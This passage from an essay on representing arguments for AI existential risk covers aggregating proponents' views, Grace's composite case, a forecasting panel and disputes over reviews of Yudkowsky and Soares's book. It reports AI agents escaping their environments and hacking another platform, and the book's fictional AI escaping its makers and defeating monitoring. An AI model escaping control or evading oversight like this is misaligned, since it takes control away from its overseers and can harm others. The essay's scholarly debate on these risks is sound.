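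Yarrow asked where this better form was. Yudkowsky and Soares had written the book carefully, as an up-to-date statement of their argument, so a critic could reasonably take it as the best version. Scholars of Aristotle compare versions of the same argument across his works, but critics don't usually do that for living authors who aren't well known.

Tristan answered by leaving out the alien preferences. In this version, a superintelligence that pursued anything short of what humans collectively want would be disastrous, and we can't define what humans collectively want, so we should expect disaster. Tristan credited this version to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety. Tristan had also discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book with friends, who found flaws in it and then ways to repair them.

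Yarrow replied that this would be a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly reject strongly. Alien preferences matter to their case for AI doom, though perhaps not to every such case. Yarrow suggested that Tristan publish the repaired version separately, but conceded the broader point that it isn't reasonable to say that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares, or their book, refutes the views of the AI safety community as a whole.

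I think they were both right, about different questions.

Yarrow read the book better than Tristan did, though Tristan gave the better account of what the essay's opening promised. Tristan's discussion group is the interesting detail for a critic who cares about influence. If readers routinely repair the book's argument before they accept it, the repaired version is the one that persuades them, and a critic would have to ask them what it is.

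Yarrow also gave the plainest defence of Barnett and colleagues' choice, saying that essays like theirs are needed because so many people in the effective altruism community and elsewhere believe Yudkowsky and Soares are right. This defence rests on a claim about influence, which someone could check.

### Is Yudkowsky still the most influential?

The book gives Yudkowsky a strong claim to public influence, because it was a bestseller and even people who never open it learn its conclusion from the cover. But sales don't measure how many people it persuaded. Barnett and colleagues, for example, read it closely and thought less of the argument afterwards.

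Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have a different kind of influence, which comes from their scientific work. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, and Bengio has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned. In May 2023 both of them, along with Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A politician can cite any of these people without having to defend the near-certainty view.

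A lawsuit from November 2026 gives some idea of which warnings are useful in court. The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite harmful actions by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

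The nonprofits begin their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with an incident from July, when hundreds of AI agents got out of their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another organisation's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. This is the kind of smaller failure Garfinkel expected to see before any catastrophe. He hoped people would learn from such failures, but the nonprofits say the companies can't prevent catastrophic harm. A critic who had focused on refuting Yudkowsky's analogies would have very little to say about the incident or the nonprofits' claim.

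As examples of company leaders recognising the risk, Swenson quotes Amodei, who gave a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio don't appear in her report. Her choice of quotes is only weak evidence about influence, since a journalist covering a lawsuit against AI companies would naturally quote the people who run them. The nonprofits also had a tactical reason to use the companies' words, because a defendant can dismiss an outsider's warning as alarmist more easily than its own. They may have chosen to quote Amodei even if Yudkowsky was the one who persuaded them to worry.

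Company leaders can also act on their own warnings. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* on a separate suit accusing the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Yudkowsky has wanted AI development to stop for years, but he doesn't run an AI company.

The best remaining reason to treat him as the representative proponent is his influence on the others. He and Bostrom brought many people into the field, and some of those people have since influenced others. But it would be a mistake to credit him with everything that followed and answer only him, because, as Adamczewski found, proponents changed the argument as they passed it on. Objections that defeat the original can fail against a version without the sudden jump.

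A critic in late 2026 who is concerned with influence on the public and the law would therefore do better to start with the company leaders and the famous scientists. They are harder to answer than Yudkowsky in one respect, because many people believe them because of who they are. News reports give Amodei's one-in-four estimate without an argument, so the critic has to find the reasons he has given elsewhere or explain why someone in his position might be wrong about his own technology. Showing that nobody can be 99% sure of doom would do neither of these things.

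## Answering the most typical version

Suppose somebody tells the council that your neighbours want the road closed to cars. The best argument for closing it might come from the engineer at number 12, and the only letter the council has read might come from number 30, but neither would show whether your neighbours want it closed. To find that out, someone has to ask them.

Critics often make claims about proponents as a group, such as "AI safety people think that…". Testing such a claim means finding out what the group's members usually think, and quoting the cleverest or most famous member doesn't do that. Answering the most typical version is little use for finding out whether AI is dangerous, because most of a group may hold a false belief, or a true one for poor reasons. But it suits Sam's remark to Ruth that nobody serious believes in certain doom, if by "serious" he meant only the people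 he works with.

### Whom to count, and how

Say Ruth visits Sam's office, where five people worry about AI. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 95%. Sam's estimate is 10%, the median, so he can fairly call himself typical. If Ruth takes the mean instead, she gets 25.4%, which nobody in the office believes. Four of the estimates are well below it, and the fifth is about 70 points above. If the colleague at 95% resigned, the mean would drop to 8%, while the median would only move to 7.5%.

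A funder who trusted all five people equally might want the mean, because it gives some weight to the possibility that the colleague at 95% is right. But it would be false to say that people in Sam's office tend to put the risk at one in four.

Ruth also made a choice when she went to that office. MIRI's staff gave an average answer of 80% to one of Bensinger's questions in 2021, the safety leaders polled in February 2026 had a median of 25%, and AI researchers in general had a median of 5% in 2023. A critic can make proponents sound extreme by citing MIRI, or relaxed by citing AI researchers in general, although many of those researchers aren't proponents.

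People who sign public statements are easy to sample because their names are already on a list. But a signature on the May 2023 statement shows only that the signatory accepts its one sentence, which gives no reasons. A text that hundreds of people can sign usually leaves out whatever they disagree about, so a critic will find very little in it to refute.

### A majority for every premise

Ruth might do better to ask about arguments instead of numbers. She tries three premises on Joan, Peter and Maya, who work down the corridor from Sam:

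- AI will overtake us suddenly.
- It will have aims that its makers didn't intend.
- It will take power by force.

Joan, Peter and Maya are all proponents of the case for AI existential risk, but for different reasons. Joan expects AI to improve gradually and to turn on us only after years of progress. Peter thinks it will do exactly what its owner wants, and that the owner will be a dictator. Maya thinks we will hand over power willingly because the systems are so useful.

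| | Sudden | Unintended aims | Takes power by force | Accepts all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | no | yes | yes | no |
| Peter | yes | no | yes | no |
| Maya | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ruth could truthfully write of each premise that most people down the corridor accept it. But if she combined the premises and called the result their view, she would be describing a position that none of them holds.

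List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. In one example, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so a majority accepts each condition, yet all three vote against the guard. Legal scholars had already noticed the same problem in courts. Most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only a minority find both and hold the defendant liable.

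A cleverer voting system wouldn't rescue Ruth. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining yes-or-no judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are consistent and complete.
- It gives everyone's judgments equal weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's answer on each depends only on who accepts that proposition.
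- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views, including whatever those views imply.

An exception arises when an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority about every proposition. If proponents differed only in how worried they were, a critic could interview that person. But proponents also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Joan, Peter and Maya can't form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a premise that the other two accept.

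List and Pettit leave degrees of confidence aside, but the same difficulty arises with probabilities. Suppose each of the three people gives 90% to the premises they accept and 10% to the one they reject, in each case assuming the earlier premises are true. The median for every premise is 90%, and the three medians multiply to about 73%. Yet each person's own figures multiply to only about 8%. A critic who used these medians would report that the three think this kind of takeover likely, when all of them think it very unlikely.

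Longer arguments make the gap easier to miss. If 80% of proponents accept each of five premises, and their answers are independent, only about 33% accept all five (0.8⁵). Real answers are seldom independent. The same 80% might accept every premise, or a different fifth of the group might reject each one, so that nobody accepts the whole argument. A critic can be certain that most of the group accepts all five only if each premise has more than 90% support. None of the nine statements that Field put to AI experts got more than 77%.

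So a composite can be a position that nobody holds, even if the critic has been honest. Unlike a hollow man, which is invented, Ruth's composite came entirely from people she spoke to. She could have avoided the mistake by also asking each person whether they accepted the three premises together.

### Grace's basic case

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, built a composite version of the argument in order to look for holes in it. Her outline has three claims. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. If they are, they will probably want outcomes about as bad for us as an empty universe. And if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

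In a note, Grace says she based her outline on "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". She hadn't reviewed the literature, and she warned that other people might already have filled some of the gaps she found. The evidence that her outline is typical is therefore a well-placed insider's recollection, which is worth something, but less than a survey would be. AI Impacts (2022), the research group she works for, advertised the essay as sixteen weaknesses in "the classic argument for AI risk", which makes the outline sound more settled than her note does.

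She did leave room for proponents who disagree with one another. The claim about control requires only that superhuman AI would either destroy us rapidly or gradually accumulate power, so Joan could accept it as easily as someone who expects a sudden takeover. Peter still wouldn't recognise his own argument, because he isn't worried about what the AI itself wants.

One of Grace's best objections also shows why composites are hard to criticise. She points out that "goal-directed" may mean different things at different steps. Companies will pay for AI that gets things done, which is a reason to expect goal-directed systems of some kind. But the claim that most goals would be deadly is strongest for a system that consistently takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal. Grace imagines a machine that tidies your house by following a huge number of simple rules about where to move next.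 It would reliably leave the house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier, let alone trying to take control of the world's resources to do so.

If one author had written both steps, this objection might show that the author had changed the meaning of a word halfway through. But Grace's argument is a composite, so the shift may have appeared only when Grace combined claims from proponents who each used the word consistently, some in the weaker sense and others in the stronger. To find out, a critic would have to check a particular person's text.

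The same goes for her argument about corporations. She rewrites the outline with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and gets the conclusion that corporations will probably take the future from us, which few people believe. She expects proponents to reply that corporations aren't clever enough, or that they consist of humans who can restrain them, and says the original argument should then include this. It should, but details like these are easily lost when someone condenses years of conversations into a page, so their absence from the outline is weak evidence that proponents leave them out.

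At least one respondent recognised the argument as their own. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* considers all three claims likely, and says that a change of mind about any of them would change its overall assessment of the risk. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from one person who accepts the whole argument and relies on every part of it. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) were less satisfied, and replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work had already dealt with some of Grace's objections and that the others disappeared if the argument was changed slightly.

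Proponents can almost always say that a composite isn't their own argument, since none of them is committed to its exact wording. This is a good reply if they then state the version they prefer, which gives the critic a named proponent's argument to answer. But we can't tell from a couple of written responses how many proponents would have accepted Grace's outline.

She concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she didn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. That makes her a moderate proponent herself. She didn't tell her readers that they could ignore everyone else.

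*Why They Disagree* contains composites that an algorithm assembled from what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers conclude that optimists and pessimists differ mainly about causes and forecasts, rather than morals. They count it as an advantage that they didn't need access to the people concerned. This saves time, but it also means the guests had no chance to correct misreadings of their views. The sample is also limited to people Fridman chose to invite.

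### Barnett looks for something to answer

Matthew Barnett wanted to answer the effective altruism community as a whole about two years before he and his colleagues at Mechanize wrote their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed a dozen points on which he thought he disagreed with most of its members, including how bad it would be for humans to lose power and whether AI systems would unite against us. He then asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best article or set of articles arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was above 10%.

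He had considered Carlsmith's report, which was thorough and seemed to cover the community's concerns. But he worried that Carlsmith, whose initial estimate of the risk was 5%, didn't represent people with much higher estimates. A report's reasoning can evidently be typical of a community even if its conclusion isn't.

One person told him his search would be unsatisfying because there was no real "EA perspective" to find, and suggested picking one proponent's worldview or talking to one or two people he disagreed with. Others recommended Karnofsky's blog series on why this could be the most important century, or Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect doom. Greenblatt said he found no comprehensive article both reasonable and up to date, but offered several partial ones.

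Barnett leaned towards two of Greenblatt's suggestions because they made a detailed case that researchers still seemed broadly comfortable endorsing. This was a sensible test, since somebody who endorses a text has at least considered its premises together, which Joan, Peter and Maya never did. He preferred not to criticise Yudkowsky's list, although he disagreed with it even more strongly, because he guessed that MIRI's views had already received more than their share of criticism.

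He wasn't sure he would ever write the reply. In 2025 he and his colleagues complained that there was no standard argument to respond to. He had asked for one and received a reading list. By then Yudkowsky and Soares had published their book, and the essay had a different purpose, so he had reasons to change his target. But his earlier reason for avoiding MIRI still applied to anyone who wanted to know what most proponents think.

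Barnett also suspected that "a majority or a substantial minority" of the community would let 90% of humanity die, for example of ageing, to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. This is important if true. No article could have settled it, but a poll could check it. Until somebody runs one, a critic should call it a guess, as Barnett did.

### Several names, or several groups

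The simplest remedy is to replace "proponents think" with the names of three or four people who think different things. A later list of arguments by AI Impacts does something like this. For example, it names Carlsmith, Grace and Alexander as people who have favourably discussed the argument that AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic. Readers can look up what each of them wrote, and a critic who misreads Carlsmith misdescribes one person rather than a movement.

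Naming proponents takes up space, however, and someone still has to choose the names. Discussing an argument favourably is also not quite the same as accepting it, so a critic who treated all three people named as believers might be creating another composite.

Someone with less room can describe groups instead. Ngo sorted people who work on alignment into five clusters, and one of Barnett's respondents recommended the list to him. It includes these three:

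- **MIRI**, with Yudkowsky and Soares, expects doom with very high probability, because of ideas like instrumental convergence and AI systems that deceive their makers.
- **Structural risk**, with Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger and Andrew Critch, thinks doom more likely than not, but focuses on how many AI systems would interact and what competition would select for.
- **Constellation**, named after a shared office and including Christiano, Shlegeris and Karnofsky, is more optimistic than the other two and concentrates on AI that seeks power.

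Averaging these clusters would lose the most useful information, that two groups of pessimists are pessimistic for different reasons. But Ngo drew the boundaries from his own knowledge of the field, and another insider might have drawn them elsewhere. Sam's office would split into one cluster of four people at 15% or below and another with a single person. That describes the office better than 25.4% does, though it still groups the person at 2% with the person at 15%.

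### Asking a panel

The most thorough remedy is to gather people who disagree and let them correct one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of doing this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023.

The organisers recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff suggested some of these people.

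Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
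|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Very little of this movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. "Existential catastrophe" here also meant only extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for a million years. A future in which people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule wouldn't count, so these figures aren't comparable with the safety leaders' 25%.

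Pooling the two groups would also have produced an estimate that no participant held. At the start, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 4%, so the median of all 22 people was 3.5%.

A panel can also face the discursive dilemma if it votes on one premise at a time, as *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* points out. Rosenberg and colleagues reduced this danger by keeping each person's answers together. They asked each participant how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened, and checked whether the answers were consistent with that participant's overall estimate. They then compared all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, as well as the group medians.

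Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. But a commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the study, noticed that the skeptics' summary omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The skeptics may have overlooked an important argument, or they may have left it out because they had hardly heard it, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant in support of it.

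Members of the concerned group sometimes disagreed enormously. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Six of the 11 thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make one more likely. Two participants, given the pseudonyms Vincent and Stella, show how far apart they were. Vincent put the risk at 60% if such growth happened, because it would mean that very powerful AI existed. Stella put it at 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, and she took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that they were measuring many sets of views, not two.

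A critic with 800 words to write can't copy this method. It took eight weeks, paid participants and about 35 moderated calls to learn what 22 people thought in the spring of 2023. The organisers also chose people for how strongly they disagreed, so we can't infer what proponents in general believe from the concerned group's 20%. The labels are doubtful too. One skeptic, called Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". He was arguing that the danger is serious, which makes him a proponent as well, but anyone who took the typical view from the concerned group alone would have left him out.

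## A worked case: the dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but soon after the book came out in September 2025, reviewers were accusing one another of misreporting it. The most useful of these disputes were among people who all think AI could take over the world. They argued in public and at length, so we can check many of the accusations against what people wrote.

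### The thesis and the treaty

The title leaves out the condition about present techniques and understanding of AI. In the full thesis, which appears in *IABIED Book Review*, the builder can also be "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". "Anywhere" explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty, since a ban in one country is not enough if a single reckless builder elsewhere can kill everyone.

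The condition about techniques is harder to interpret. The thesis has to cover any improvements in safety methods that researchers are likely to make if superintelligence comes soon. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), Max Harms, who works at MIRI, calls it a "dumb" defence of the book to limit the thesis to the exact methods we have now, because the outcome depends on how good our methods are when somebody builds a superintelligence. The thesis doesn't cover a civilisation that stops, spends a long time learning how to build one properly, and then starts again. As Harms understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares think such a civilisation could and should build a superintelligence.

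The AI publication Transformer set out their demands in *Book Review: 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2025):

- An international authority would monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. (Harms puts the price of eight at over $200,000.)
- Publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques would be illegal.
- Treaties would enforce these rules everywhere, backed by the threat of bombing data centres.

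Critics can easily misreport both the book's thesis and its demands. Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, complained that the book presents doom as a foregone conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that this isn't how contingent predictions work. He is right, because the book predicts doom only if someone builds superintelligent AI, and Robinson left out that condition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports the demand as an immediate stop to "all AI research". That is too broad, since MIRI does not object to self-driving cars or to narrow AI for medical research, though a ban on publishing would still affect a lot of people.

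### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

MacAskill reviewed the book in a post on X that had over 100,000 views. He wrote that he thought the risk of misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important", and he praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they believe. But he was disappointed by their arguments, and made four main objections:

- **Evolution is a poor guide to how hard alignment is.** Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and got creatures who invent birth control and calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as hard to predict from its training. MacAskill answered that AI developers can do things evolution couldn't, such as testing a mind in many environments, correcting it in detail and partly looking inside it.
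- **The book skips the crucial period.** Between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, people could use huge amounts of AI labour to help align the next generation of systems, which could help with the generation after that.
- **Imperfect alignment needn't be catastrophic.** An AI with the wrong goals might dislike risk, for example, and prefer a deal with humans to an attempt at takeover.
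- **The proposed ban is a bad plan.** He thought it extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful if it gave laggards time to catch up with the leading companies, and a distraction from better technical and governance work.

In a long response, *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger wrote that, as far as he could tell, MacAskill agreed that companies were racing to build something that threatened the whole world, and was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". Bensinger thought MacAskill must therefore expect researchers to have enough time, the careful companies to make no important mistakes, and the careless ones to behave responsibly too. He thought MacAskill must also believe that governments shouldn't monitor computing power, and that whoever built a superintelligence would use it wisely.

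Shlegeris was shocked by the description and called it "a ridiculous straw man" in a private conversation that Bensinger later posted under his own article. He at first suspected dishonesty or sloppiness, but came to think that Bensinger was genuinely confused. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill found the situation pretty scary, thought the companies reckless and incompetent compared with what the stakes called for, and put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%.

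MacAskill then replied that Shlegeris and others were right about the misunderstanding. He went through Bensinger's statements about him, writing "Definitely disagree" under several of them. He considered takeover risk "high, but not extremely high", giving 1% to 40% as an example, and put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. He wanted "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage.

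### Checking the accusations

| Who described whom | The description | What the person had written | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger on MacAskill | He wants governments to let the race go on | He called takeover risk enormously important and wanted other governance measures | Straw man |
| Bensinger on MacAskill | He opposes monitoring of computing power | He rejected the book's proposal as a whole, and monitoring is part of it | False, but his wording invited it |
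| Bensinger on MacAskill | He thinks AI that does AI research won't speed things up too much | Elsewhere, he had called for preparation for a massive acceleration | Straw man, built on a real difference |
| Bensinger on MacAskill | He trusts the builders of superintelligence to use it well | Elsewhere, he had argued that we may waste the future even if alignment goes fine | Straw man |
| MacAskill on Yudkowsky and Soares | They use evolution to show how hard alignment is | They do, but they also give other arguments | Incomplete |
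| Collier on Yudkowsky and Soares | They think studying present AI can't teach us anything | They think it won't teach us enough | Straw man |

MacAskill was partly to blame for the confusion over monitoring. He had quoted a sentence from the book about making it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, then rejected "the positive proposal" without saying which parts he disliked. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that MacAskill's passage implied a crazy worldview if read literally, but that MacAskill was very unlikely to have meant it that way. MacAskill accepted that he had worded it badly.

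The case shows why Walton wants critics to give absent opponents the benefit of the doubt. Bensinger said that he might have misunderstood, and he linked to the corrections at the top of his article. But he had inferred a long list of beliefs from a short review, and he had to discount the sentence that fitted them worst. When Shlegeris asked how he had interpreted "enormously important", he said the line hadn't stood out to him. He thought it might be a polite way of describing a risk of one in 10,000.

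Bensinger blamed this partly on his memory of an earlier MacAskill, who he thought had been mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. MacAskill asked which earlier version he meant, since even his first book had recommended work on such catastrophes. Shlegeris suggested a more general cause. He thinks that if you tell people at MIRI that something will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, they often think you are proposing a plan that guarantees it. Someone who says an old bridge will probably hold because few lorries use it isn't proposing light traffic as a safety plan, and may well want the bridge repaired.

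Shlegeris also asked some AI models, which agreed that the summary was unfair to the review. This is slight evidence that he wasn't just relying on what he knew about MacAskill personally, but AI models often agree with the person asking.

Bensinger complained in turn that MacAskill had strawmanned MIRI "a dozen different ways", and found it funny how little anyone seemed to care. He added that this didn't excuse his own mistakes. He didn't list the dozen strawmen in that conversation, but the main candidates are in his article.

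Bensinger's complaint about evolution is partly fair. MacAskill left out some of the support for an argument that the book does make. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the differences between evolution and engineering, and they spend two later chapters on why the companies' plans would fail. Bensinger also restates the argument without evolution. He says that training an AI for success tends to produce a tangle of drives that balance one another only under training conditions, and that developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. One of his examples is a safety measure that worked in English and failed when users switched to Portuguese. MacAskill's reply is still relevant to this version, because better testing and better tools for looking inside an AI would help developers find such problems.

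The same thread contains a misplaced accusation of a straw man. Habryka guessed that MacAskill had read the book as proposing a ban on owning more than eight chips. Someone replied that this was a straw man, because eight chips is a possible threshold for monitoring, not for a ban. The correction is accurate, but MacAskill hadn't written the claim about a ban, and Habryka was trying to explain MacAskill's objection, not to attack the book.

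### "Irrelevant" or "insufficient"

Bensinger borrowed another correction from Joe Collman. Yudkowsky and Soares think work on present AI systems is insufficient, but people often report them as thinking it is irrelevant because those systems are so unlike a superintelligence.

Saying that safety research is insufficient is different from saying that it is irrelevant. Suppose that a superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone without any safety research, and that the research now under way lowers this to 80%. The research would be insufficient by any sane standard, but not irrelevant, since it would save everyone in one case out of ten. A critic who lists useful discoveries refutes the claim that the research is irrelevant, but not the claim that it is insufficient.

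MacAskill accepted the correction and asked what it achieved. If present work could help at all, he asked, how could anyone be sure enough that it would fall short, even with AI assistance and extra time, to conclude that only a global moratorium would meaningfully reduce the risk? This is a good reply. In the example, people who can't get a moratorium should still do the research, and probably more of it.

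MIRI would reject the example's numbers. When a colleague of Bensinger's was asked how much progress humans and AI systems short of superhuman could make on alignment during a race, the answer, in Bensinger's paraphrase, was "basically none". The colleague thinks people in a race will find shallow patches, and that AI clever enough to do better will probably be too dangerous to trust. Someone who believes this can still call alignment research "insufficient" and think it would be very valuable if the race stopped. But research that makes almost no progress is close to irrelevant for anyone deciding what to fund while the race continues, so it is understandable that critics confuse "insufficient" with "irrelevant".

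A commenter on Bensinger's article challenged MacAskill to explain how many small measures could add up to delaying AGI by several decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill doesn't need the measures to delay AGI by that long. He thinks the risk is already well below 50%, so a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth having. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, the same measure would still leave it above 85%.

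### Which claim a reviewer should answer

After clearing up most of the misunderstandings, Shlegeris and Bensinger still disagreed about what MacAskill should have written. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre their book on the claim that, on current trends, building superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He thought they hadn't justified this claim, and hadn't emphasised much weaker claims that mattered more for decisions. In his view, a reviewer could therefore reasonably respond to the claim they did emphasise.

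Bensinger thought that MacAskill agreed with MIRI about most of what mattered: that the situation is crazy and the companies irresponsible, that part of the danger comes from rogue AI and not just from misuse, and that governments should get involved, monitor computing power and perhaps slow things down. He considered these points overwhelmingly more important than whether the risk was 20–50% or something worse. He accepted that critics may attack a less important claim that Yudkowsky and Soares had emphasised, but he wanted a review that reached 100,000 people to convey the points of agreement as well.

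Some of MIRI's supporters put this more sharply. The writer Aella imagined a man who publishes a book to warn the public about an asteroid, and his fellow scientists complain that he never addressed their objection that the asteroid is 20% slower. It's a good joke, but an asteroid's speed can determine whether people should try to deflect it or build shelters.

Shlegeris was right about what reviewers owe an author. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, wrote that when a book's central claim is that we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether this is correct. If reviewers had to answer a weaker claim whenever one was available, nobody could test a strong one. Bensinger made a weaker claim when he said that even on MacAskill's assumptions there was a double-digit chance of ruin, and that nobody would let their family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance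 of crashing. MacAskill replied that a 10% chance of ruin was neither what Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing for nor what he had been arguing against. The plane comparison gives good reason for alarm, but it doesn't support the view that ruin is nearly certain.

But Bensinger was asking for very little. One commenter in the thread said they would have felt dramatically better about the review if MacAskill had added one sentence about how much it would help to be able to slow AI down later. MacAskill included such a sentence in his reply and said he was "very happy to say" it. He could have put it in the review without weakening any of his objections.

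They also agreed less than Bensinger hoped. MacAskill wants the option to slow AI down later but is fairly agnostic about slowing it down now. When he wrote his reply, he leaned towards the view that a speed-up would be mildly good, partly because society would start paying attention sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development now. The two sides would give a government different advice about what to do this year, partly because their probabilities differ.

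MacAskill mainly worried that readers would take the wrong strategy from the book. They might neglect easier improvements, or centralise AI development so tightly that a few people could use it to seize power. Or they might give up because they decide that a ban lasting decades will never happen.

MacAskill was also thinking of a conversation from the year before, when he had tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety. This person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the field's philanthropic funding. The conversation was "a total misfire", because the person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed at having to hear an idea they considered dumb. MacAskill guessed that an article Yudkowsky had written for *TIME* was a big factor.

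The donor mistook one proponent's real proposal for the whole field's, so MacAskill had to answer for a policy he doesn't support. But this is only one conversation, and the link to Yudkowsky's article is a guess. The book can't have caused the misunderstanding, since it wasn't out yet. We also don't know how many people gave money or changed careers because of the same article. MacAskill was agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good than harm by promoting their view.

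Shlegeris's earlier review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, avoided this argument by making clear that he dismissed neither the risk nor the whole book. He wrote that he wasn't persuaded of the thesis and that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to address crucial counterarguments. He thought the last part, with the recommendations, was pretty bad and probably worth skipping. But he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and hoped more people would read them.

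### Did Collier review the book or the blog posts?

Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, was much harsher. In *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), her review in the magazine Asterisk, she wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had once made a coherent case for doom and that this book was worse. She advised anyone who wanted to understand Yudkowsky to read his old blog posts instead, because "at least you'll be getting the real argument".

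Those posts, mostly from 2005 to 2008, describe an AI that rapidly improves itself until it can outthink all of humanity (an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM"). Collier thought Yudkowsky and Soares still needed something like it. They say we get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She thought this was plausible only if the superintelligence arrived suddenly, so that nothing we had learned from weaker systems would help. Yet she found just two sentences about fast progress in the introduction, and no defence of the idea.

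Harms replied that the argument doesn't need FOOM, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written their fictional disaster without it. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from its makers and takes over the world, but it doesn't improve itself into a vast superintelligence until after humans have lost control. Mowshowitz felt that Collier was "arguing with a phantom".

Collier conceded part of the point in a reply under Harms's article. She said her drafts had distinguished between FOOM, fast progress and a sudden jump, but she had ended up using the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book required a radical jump between the first AGI and whatever came before it. In the book's story, Sable's makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it emerges able and willing to escape. One reader pointed out that earlier AI systems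 in the story think about how to avoid retraining, and that Sable's makers, not Sable, had given it the wordless form of reasoning that makes it hard to supervise. Another accepted that correction but thought most of Collier's point survived, since Sable later develops a new way of thinking and the tools for monitoring it fail.

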